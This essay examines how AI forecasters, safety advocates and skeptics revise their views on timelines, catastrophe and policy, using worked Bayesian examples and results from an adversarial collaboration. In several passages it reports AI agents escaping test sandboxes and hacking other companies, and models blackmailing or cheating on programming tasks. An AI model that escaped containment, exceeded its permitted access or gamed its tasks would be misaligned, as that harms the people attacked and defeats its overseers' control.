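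Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. Their forecasts changed sharply on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

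All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

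The authors' own model gave this outcome less than a 4% chance, so they should revise their views substantially. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong and listed possible explanations, but could not settle on one. They relied heavily on a single report, and METR said that it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the simple extrapolations in the post put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one method, though several of the methods use similar data.

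Other people moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's report and noted that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel's reputation was not tied to the *AI 2027* scenario, which makes it more likely that he changed his view because of the evidence rather than loyalty to the scenario. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

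Another concern is that the revisions come in long runs in the same direction. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier between 2018 and 2022, later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. If forecasters take full account of each piece of news, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next, so long runs suggest that they respond too little each time, as Tetlock's experts did. But with so few revisions, chance could also produce such runs, and every month without AGI pushes a median forecast slightly later anyway.

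The group's role has changed too. Posts on the AI Futures Project's blog from July and August 2026 set out a long-term plan and proposals for regulation, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The November post calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Moving their forecasts to later dates caused the forecasters some embarrassment in 2025. Doing so again in 2027 would also weaken the case for a policy they have urged on Congress, so it would be stronger evidence of openness than their recent move towards earlier dates.

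### Bengio's two changes of mind

Bengio changed his views on AI timelines, danger and policy within a few months. He had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but did not take them seriously until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within years or a few decades. He had already signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he began to campaign for regulation.

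He explained his earlier resistance in an August 2023 essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had resisted partly because he wanted to feel that his work did good, and partly because he had built his reputation on the research that he would now have to describe as dangerous.

This was a statement against interest from one of the most respected people in the field, and few public figures on either side have made a comparable reversal. His explanation is less reliable than the reversal, because people who have changed their minds can easily attribute their old view to emotion and their new one to evidence. Such an explanation also implies that colleagues who still disagree are protecting their feelings.

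By January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic. In the interview with Goldman he credited LawZero's work on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without having goals of its own. People known for warning about AI seldom announce that they have become less worried, so this is some evidence that he is open to changing his mind. But this time the change also served his interests, because he was promoting his own technical remedy, and its success would make his organisation more important.

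A new safety method that works is a good reason for hope. Bengio's increased optimism would be easier to trust if researchers with no connection to LawZero examined the results and became more hopeful too, or if he had written down in advance which results would lower his estimate of the danger.

### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky made his biggest reversal before most people had heard of him. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Soares, recounts that he set out to build superintelligence in 2000, realised in 2001 that it would not necessarily be friendly, and realised in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. He gave up his own ambition, but he was young and had a much smaller audience to disappoint than he does now.

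Yudkowsky has changed his mind about what to do. His institute spent years on technical alignment research. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, which announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". In it he wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". By 2023 he was calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and the institute has since turned mainly to campaigning for one.

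Eliezer Yudkowsky has mostly refused to name a year for AGI's arrival. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that people should not expect a clear signal before it arrives. That same year he made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky joked that he hoped to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets, so the bet isn't a straightforward forecast either.

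In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky admitted to the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected such technology to become. This concession was probably easy for him to make, because more capable AI made his warning more urgent.

Yudkowsky's public estimate of the danger has barely changed for years. A New York Times reporter recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that his bluntness might put some people off, but that somebody had to say what was happening. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. He could hold that view and still be nearly certain of the danger, because superintelligence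 could take longer to arrive or governments could stop it. His decision to stop adding to his retirement savings suggests that he is sincere, but it doesn't rule out self-persuasion, since people who have persuaded themselves are also sincere.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, argues that nothing could lower these estimates of catastrophe. The forum user S.K. reproduced its essay with replies in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The company says that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make capable language models friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along. Mechanize has an interest in the question because its critics say its work will destroy the world.

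S.K. replied that no existing model could survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying to wipe them out. Good behaviour today may therefore be weak evidence of how a much stronger system would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write, in a passage that Mechanize quotes, that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside it.

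Weak evidence should still change an estimate a little. Yudkowsky stated the relevant rule himself in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: if seeing something would make you more confident, then failing to see it must make you less confident. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. They think today's models have a 90% chance of misbehaving seriously if this is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. Their confidence should then become

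- after misbehaviour: (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.855 / 0.88 ≈ 97%
- after good behaviour: (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.095 / 0.12 ≈ 79%

Bad behaviour would add only 2 points, while good behaviour would take away 16. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and other misconduct as support for their theory, so they should count the obedience of most chatbots against it, at least slightly. Yudkowsky's public statements from 2022 and 2025 give no sign that he did, although he may have thought the bad news outweighed the good.

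The events of 2026 gave him little reason to become less confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. Someone following the rule would have become slightly more confident after those events. That he held firm in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether he would have become less confident if the models had behaved well.

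### Do changing dates protect the belief in catastrophe?

These records have a pattern in common, with Bengio as the main exception.

| | When powerful AI arrives | How likely catastrophe is | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Frequent revisions in both directions | Few dated public estimates | From a scenario to detailed policy proposals and a call for a pause |
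| Bengio | Much sooner since 2023 | Higher in 2023, more hopeful by 2026 | From ordinary AI research to regulation and his own safety programme |
| Yudkowsky | Mostly declines to say | Near-certain for years | From building it, to making it safe, to stopping it |

A suspicious reader could say that revising dates lets forecasters look open-minded while they protect their main belief. Tetlock listed claiming to be wrong only about timing among the defences forecasters use, and Martin gave up her prediction of a flood but kept her belief in extraterrestrials. Almost any date can also support the demand that governments act, either because powerful AI is coming next year and the need is urgent or because it is ten years away and there is still time.

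The AI Futures Project's revisions only partly fit this suspicion. A group that wanted to protect its main belief would postpone the date whenever it came near, as the 2025 revisions arguably did. But in November 2026 the group moved the date earlier, close enough for readers to check within about a year, risking a failure it could easily have avoided.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that there is much more evidence about timing than about the odds of catastrophe. New models appear every few months, and researchers measure what they can do, how much they earn and how much they speed up programmers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* score forecasters against such results. Nobody can score a P(doom) in the same way. Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)*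 that people who find the question too complicated "just make up a number". Anyone who followed the evidence faithfully would therefore revise their dates often but rarely change their odds of catastrophe.

This reply explains a good deal, but it doesn't justify leaving the odds unchanged. A later arrival gives safety researchers more time, so someone who becomes more worried when the predicted dates move closer should become less worried when they move away. Lifland's dated history covers arrival dates but not whether the group's fears eased in 2025.

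Evidence about danger is no longer that scarce, but people disagree about how to interpret it. Models have escaped test environments, and every day millions of people use models that behave well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, but they disagreed about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice, a question that no new benchmark score would settle.

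Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots with human feedback, has given separate answers on timing, danger and policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies go ahead as fast as they can, and wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment catch up. Because he gives a separate estimate of the danger and ties it to a course of action, listeners can later check whether he lowered it when the labs slowed down or a safety method worked.

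The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be a harder test if its exception for a "substantial deliberate slowdown" is clearly defined. The labs have already paused some training for weeks at a time. If the superhuman researcher does not appear, the project could blame such pauses or move the date again. Either response would be easier to judge if the project said now how long a pause would have to last to count, and whether a missed date would change its estimate of the danger.

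## How have AI skeptics responded to the advances of 2025 and 2026?

Every new model tests the views of capability skeptics, but not those of people who expect a catastrophe. In 2026, AI systems helped solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics, and well-known skeptics had to decide how much to change their minds.

### Marcus's scorecard

Gary Marcus publishes lists of predictions and grades them later, so his record is easier to check than most. In December 2025, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct.

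Some of the 17 predictions contradicted what prominent people expected. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, said that AGI would not arrive that year and that AI agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses. Other predictions were much safer: copyright lawsuits would continue, government safety institutes would have little legal power to stop a dangerous model, and AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce.

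If "high confidence" means about 95%, a forecaster should get about 16 of 17 predictions right. By his own grading, Marcus was about that accurate. But his score doesn't show that he was better at forecasting than other people, since many of them would have made the same predictions.

Marcus put his riskier predictions in lower-confidence categories, which the count leaves out. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. In December 2025 he wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, although valuations might rise further before they fell. Some of the experts Tetlock studied defended themselves in a similar way, saying they were wrong only about timing, but Marcus had claimed only medium confidence. A year earlier he had admitted more bluntly that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" and their willingness to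 fund OpenAI.

For 2026, Marcus predicted that

- AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027
- humanoid robots for the home would produce many demonstrations and very few products
- work would increase on world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules
- Wall Street would continue to lose confidence in generative AI
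- a backlash against AI would grow, and AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections.

He added that he expected these predictions to do worse than the previous year's, because the field had become more open to new ideas and so harder to predict. He may well have been sincere, but the caveat lets him claim to have been right whether the predictions hold or fail.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

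Marcus also made a public bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

If *p* is the probability that AI passes, Brundage breaks even when

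2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. The break-even point stays the same, because Brundage would gain control of $2,000 by winning and lose control of $20,000 by losing.

Brundage therefore needed to be very confident to take the bet, whereas Marcus's side was favorable even for someone who thought AI had an 85% chance of passing. The text includes a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which would suit a mild skeptic as well as an extreme one.

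The tasks come in three levels of difficulty.

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film well enough to explain its plot and characters, do the same for a new novel, write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
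- **The best people in the world:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

In December 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had solved any. A year later, the proof task looks closest to done. In September 2026, an OpenAI model used Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to check a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The bet sets a slightly different task, in which an AI must translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a formal language, although the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or close to them. It would be surprising if the best systems of 2027 failed this.

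For the coding task, Marcus and Brundage asked for code that AI produces "reliably" and without bugs. There is good evidence that AI can complete large programming jobs, but weaker evidence that it can do so reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing enormous jobs when the results are easy and inexpensive to check. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI should be able to do jobs that would take a person years or even decades if half of the attempts may fail, but that the figure is more like hours or days if nine in ten must succeed.

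The discovery task will probably cause the most argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 autonomous agents, which found that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up". This was one of six remaining problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. But the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. OpenAI also spent at least $15 million on computing, while the bet suggests a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. A similar result may cost much less by the end of 2027.

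The writing tasks may decide the bet. The programmer Fernando Borretti, who is now very worried about AI, still listed invented facts and "unreadable prose" among its limitations in September 2026. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, Brundage can win only by succeeding on every other task, so he would also need to win the argument about discovery. The judges have broad discretion, and "Pulitzer-calibre" is open to interpretation.

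Forecasters can struggle to judge whether their own criteria have been met. In *Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster first thought that AI had clearly passed a mathematical milestone, then looked again and found the result "a bit more ambiguous". People other than Marcus will judge the bet, however.

### What Marcus said about the mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a broad set of new mathematical results from an internal model. Marcus (2026) responded the next day with *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, which he wrote in haste. He complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure, the system's design and training, or how often it failed. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had produced each proof in one attempt or had revised it repeatedly using Lean. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of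 Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever".

This was a reasonable response to what OpenAI had published. The results were correct, but a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts failed first, or whether the same method would work on a medical problem. Marcus also acknowledged that he might be wrong, which someone determined to protect a thesis could have left out.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved, with the help of the company's model Claude, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but he spent most of the rest of the post arguing that it meant less than people thought.

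Marcus stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months, and that as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The pair relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have no equivalent. The proof runs to 250,000 pages, and Marcus had heard of no new technique or concept in it. He compared it with the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing achievement that did not generalise to much else.

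### Had he said so in advance?

Marcus may have narrowed his thesis after the fact. He had long said that neural networks were bad at reasoning, but when they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, he said that mathematics was a special case. He writes, however, that he had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

His earlier writing partly supports him. In December 2024, the day after OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, Marcus wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo* that it might work only where developers could create huge amounts of artificial training data. He saw no evidence that it could work reliably on open-ended problems. In his predictions for 2025, he wrote that such models might be "quite good" at tasks with plentiful artificial data and only slightly better than GPT-4 at others. This didn't take much foresight,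 since he had just seen o3 do well on a difficult mathematics test, but he wrote it almost two years before the Riemann proof.

Marcus's objection about human guidance also relies on a standard set before the proof. The 2024 bet required discoveries with little or no human involvement, and by Marcus's account Alpöge was involved throughout.

Other evidence favours the less generous reading. In the bet, Marcus and Brundage put translating proofs among the tasks that push the best humans to their limits, next to Nobel-calibre discoveries. Few tasks are easier to verify, so someone who firmly expected AI to master verifiable work first might have ranked it as less difficult. Marcus had, however, taken the task from an earlier challenge. He also predicted with high confidence that "reasoning flubs" would continue in 2025, and made no exception for mathematics. His predictions for 2026 don't mention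 mathematics, where the year's most striking advances happened.

So Marcus was right about the direction, but nothing he wrote beforehand suggests that he expected an advance of this size. His prediction was also a comparison, that AI would improve more in mathematics than elsewhere. It would have been equally true if AI had only become good at school competitions. No proof could count against it, so only results outside mathematics can test it. The November post would have been more informative if Marcus had said whether he had thought such a proof likely by 2026 and whether the proof raised his estimate of what current methods can do.

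The proof fits rather well with Marcus's long-standing argument that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, since Lean is one. But a verifier can reject bad proofs without being able to find good ones, and nobody outside the project can easily tell how much of the achievement belongs to Lean and how much to the language model that came up with the steps. Marcus's own questions in October show how little the labs disclose about this.

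### LeCun changed employers and kept his view

Yann LeCun doubted language models before he had a company that would profit from those doubts. In July 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he called language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said they could not understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or plan.

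Yann LeCun confirmed in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) describes his plans for AMI Labs, which would build world models instead of larger chatbots. Meta would be a partner but not an investor. By July 2026, LeCun had raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun kept calling language models a dead end while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that many people there would probably have liked him to stop, and added, "I'm not wrong." His case suggests that salaries don't always decide what people believe, but it is weak evidence about ordinary employees because Meta could not easily silence a Turing Award winner.

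LeCun consistently dismissed talk of extinction from AI, which suited Meta because it was releasing powerful models openly. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his account of arguing vehemently inside Meta for the open release of Llama 2. His opinions matched his employer's interests, but outsiders can't tell whether either influenced the other.

He left only partly because of the disagreement over language models. He told the same audience that Meta had pulled his research group into short-term projects and had talked about restricting what the group could publish.

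LeCun held this view before he had a stake in it, but the stake could make the view harder to give up. If language models reached human-level intelligence, investors would have much less reason to fund an alternative. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he told people not to listen to the heads of AI companies because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, though as executive chairman of AMI Labs he has an interest in making those products seem limited.

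At the VivaTech conference in 2026, LeCun conceded that language models were superhuman at translation and some coding, but still denied that they offer any path to human-level intelligence. In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he objected that the industry had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on that path. He told Axios that AI was "still not very good at reasoning". The Navier–Stokes result, a few months later, is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless he would say that the reasoning came from the system around the language model.

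LeCun has also begun to produce evidence of his own. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that he and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October. They reported that a small model well supplied with training data represented the world better than a language model 660 times larger. Results like this could show that LeCun is right about world models, especially if laboratories with no stake in AMI Labs reproduce them, but they would not show that language models have stopped improving.

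LeCun's view of catastrophic risk has not changed. In October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, he told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a system during tests. He also called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded".

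LeCun has a point that better sandboxes would probably have stopped the attack. But people who fear AI have long warned about systems that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. Agents that do "exactly what they've been asked to do" and end up hacking another company fit that description. LeCun also said that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. If he is right, it is hard to justify having zero concerns about what those labs will build next. His explanation can be tested, since incidents should become rare as the labs improve their sandboxes.

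### What would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a more moderate view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a new species. They published it in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, and it became the best-known alternative to that scenario.

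Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying what would change their minds in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other, not any particular forecast of AI's effects. They call this a "very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. They also say that people who warmed to the thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it.

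People promoting an idea don't usually turn away support like that, but Narayanan and Kapoor are being consistent. If a disappointing model doesn't help their thesis, an impressive one doesn't hurt it much either, so the mathematical results of 2026 give them little reason to back away from it. The title of Narayanan's 9 October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), suggests the same distinction between what AI can do and how far it can control events.

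Only strong evidence can overturn a weak claim. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human abilities, so a fast takeoff would presumably refute them, but that test would come rather late. An earlier test would have to concern how AI spreads through society. If their account is right, for example, hospitals and courts should take much longer to change than mathematics did. They could state now, in numbers, how quickly AI would have to replace human judgment in some important industry before they would stop calling AI normal.

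They have also become more publicly committed. In a September 2025 guide, they wrote that the essay was the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned to finish a book on the framework in late 2026. The guide also includes a section on how hard it is to understand one worldview when you are committed to another, a difficulty that applies to them as well.

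### Skeptics and optimists who changed their minds

Some people have publicly changed their minds. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists and wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about AI was distracting them from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

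The technology's success shifted his views, as did the forecasting record of people who had taken it seriously. He writes that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford had predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, except that they underestimated revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which many had thought extreme, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and actual investment was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion. That level of investment also makes it harder to argue, as Marcus does, that the boom peaked in 2025.

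Matthews says two habits of thought misled him. He assumed that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for AI if it were so important, and he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now has much more trust in the people who warned early, but he does not share all their views. He still doubts that AI will soon run robot factories in the desert or that economies will grow by 30% a year.

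Matthews probably lost little by changing his mind. He now works for the funder Coefficient Giving, where his new opinion is more welcome than his old one. He discloses the job, but his post doesn't make clear whether he changed his mind before or after taking it. He suggests that the original article was more painful, because he dislikes conflict and most effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad. He also cites as evidence the careers of people he met in 2015, such as Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Their success shows that AI became important, as they had expected, but it doesn't show that they were right about the danger, and Matthews doesn't claim that it does.

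The writer Sarah Constantin changed her mind about AI's capabilities without becoming afraid of it. In April 2023 she published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", which rested mainly on doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI*, where she expected the industry to create real minds sooner or later.

Judging by the events she mentions, she wrote the post around the middle of 2024, before the advances that tested Marcus. Investors' decisions changed her mind more than any model's performance did. She had assumed that researchers with unusual ideas could not get funding and that nobody would pay to develop AI-trained robots. Then the robot company Figure AI raised $675 million. She concluded that people may be lazy and conformist, but that large rewards select for those who aren't.

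Constantin still thought that mastering the physical world requires experiments in it, and that current models lacked something essential to pursuing goals. She admitted to feeling "a little silly" and mentioned no other drawback. She also wrote that she hadn't thought seriously about what would happen after AGI arrived, so she had given up her old argument against catastrophe before she had a new one. That is more awkward to announce than a conversion, which suggests that she was not simply switching sides.

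Borretti (2026) moved the furthest on danger. *The Education of a Doomer* describes his change from optimism to being "extremely concerned". He had hoped alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem, because early language models seemed so human and understood morality well. He thinks reinforcement learning, the main source of progress since about 2024, has made models harder to understand and more prone to serious misbehaviour.

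He had also assumed that people would want to stay in control. He lost faith in this as he noticed AI-generated text in newspapers, software projects and a paper arguing against using language models in mathematics, and saw people settle online arguments by posting a chatbot's answer. If people defer to flawed systems, he reasons, they will defer more to better ones. These are his impressions, and a person who has begun to worry will notice more such examples.

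Self-persuasion may also have contributed. Borretti says he started thinking about the political consequences of AGI and then "started writing about it", and he links to four of his essays on how people could lose their economic value and political power. Writing them could have made him surer, as we would expect from the experiments. But he was also responding to events, and his earlier wishes favored the opposite view. As a teenager he dreamt of the technologies in science fiction, and AI was the first thing that made them seem close. He mentions no damage to his work or reputation, but he seems to have lost a future he was looking forward to.

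None of these writers was known mainly for doubting AI, so they had less to lose than Marcus or LeCun, and their audiences would have punished them less for changing sides. The same may be true of the programmer Andrej Karpathy. According to Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. People who have studied a subject for decades may also have better reasons to resist a sudden change of mood, so public commitment may not fully explain who changes their mind.

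### Are skeptics moving the goalposts?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that many doubters have stopped responding to evidence. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he complains of a "neverending shell game" in which doubters say that of course AI can now escape its sandbox or solve a Millennium Problem, and that nobody ever denied it. They then name something AI hasn't done yet and promise to reconsider when it does. According to Aaronson, they did deny it, and they won't reconsider.

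He recalls that twenty years ago, he and even his most skeptical colleagues would have seen such events as the time to panic. He concludes that the news of 2026, sent back to 2006, would have looked like the beginning of a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology. He says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong.

Skeptics can reply that each advance deserves scrutiny, because people often choose poor milestones. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, so it was right to drop chess as a criterion. Scrutiny also turns up facts that headlines omit. Aaronson himself notes that the Navier–Stokes proof built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that it applies when an external force acts on the fluid.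 The case without an external force remains open.

Scrutiny can also produce judgments that quickly go out of date. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Humans directed that work, so it does not flatly refute the claim, but "nowhere near" was then very hard to defend.

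Marcus made a useful logical point after the o3 demonstration, that passing a test may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. Skeptics sometimes treat "not sufficient" as if it meant "no evidence", which is a mistake. Suppose a skeptic gives current methods a 10% chance of leading to AGI, and believes they can do so only if they first solve famous mathematical problems. The skeptic gives that a 25% chance. Once it happens, the probability of AGI should become

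0.10 / 0.25 = 40%

The skeptic can still think AGI unlikely, but should raise the estimate fourfold, from 10% to 40%. If the skeptic had given the mathematical success a 50% chance, the new estimate would be 20%. Only someone who had been certain of the success could leave the estimate at 10%.

This is why it matters what skeptics wrote beforehand. Aaronson's standard from 2006 is only a recollection, whereas Marcus and Brundage wrote theirs down, with a deadline and judges. A skeptic who thinks mathematics was a special case could do the same for a field without formal proofs, such as by naming a medical discovery and setting a limit on human help.

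## Do the two sides move when they study each other's arguments?

Marcus, LeCun and Yudkowsky answer their critics in public, so it is hard to tell whether the arguments or the audience keep them from changing their minds. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a debate about AI risk mostly in private. It paid 22 people who disagreed about the risk to spend eight weeks working out why, and gave them aliases in the published results.

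*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, reports on an adversarial collaboration. In this method, opponents must show that they can describe each other's views fairly. They must also agree in advance on what evidence would bring their views closer.

The project followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts discussed threats to humanity with superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never thought through the case for danger, while others suspected that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

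### Who took part?

The 11 skeptics came from that tournament, where they had all put the chance of extinction below 1%. The researchers chose people who reasoned well and cooperated with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field.

The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It recruited them first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

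Participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week, so they had no financial reason to change their minds or to hold firm. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had extra homework, including a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question experts on AI risk.

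Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might narrow the disagreement. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when an exchange became combative.

### How did the forecasts change?

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

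| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to 20, but little of the change came from the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six mentioned the government or public response to AI risk, which was growing quickly in the months after GPT-4 appeared. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55%, partly because of the forum discussions, after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive for a while.

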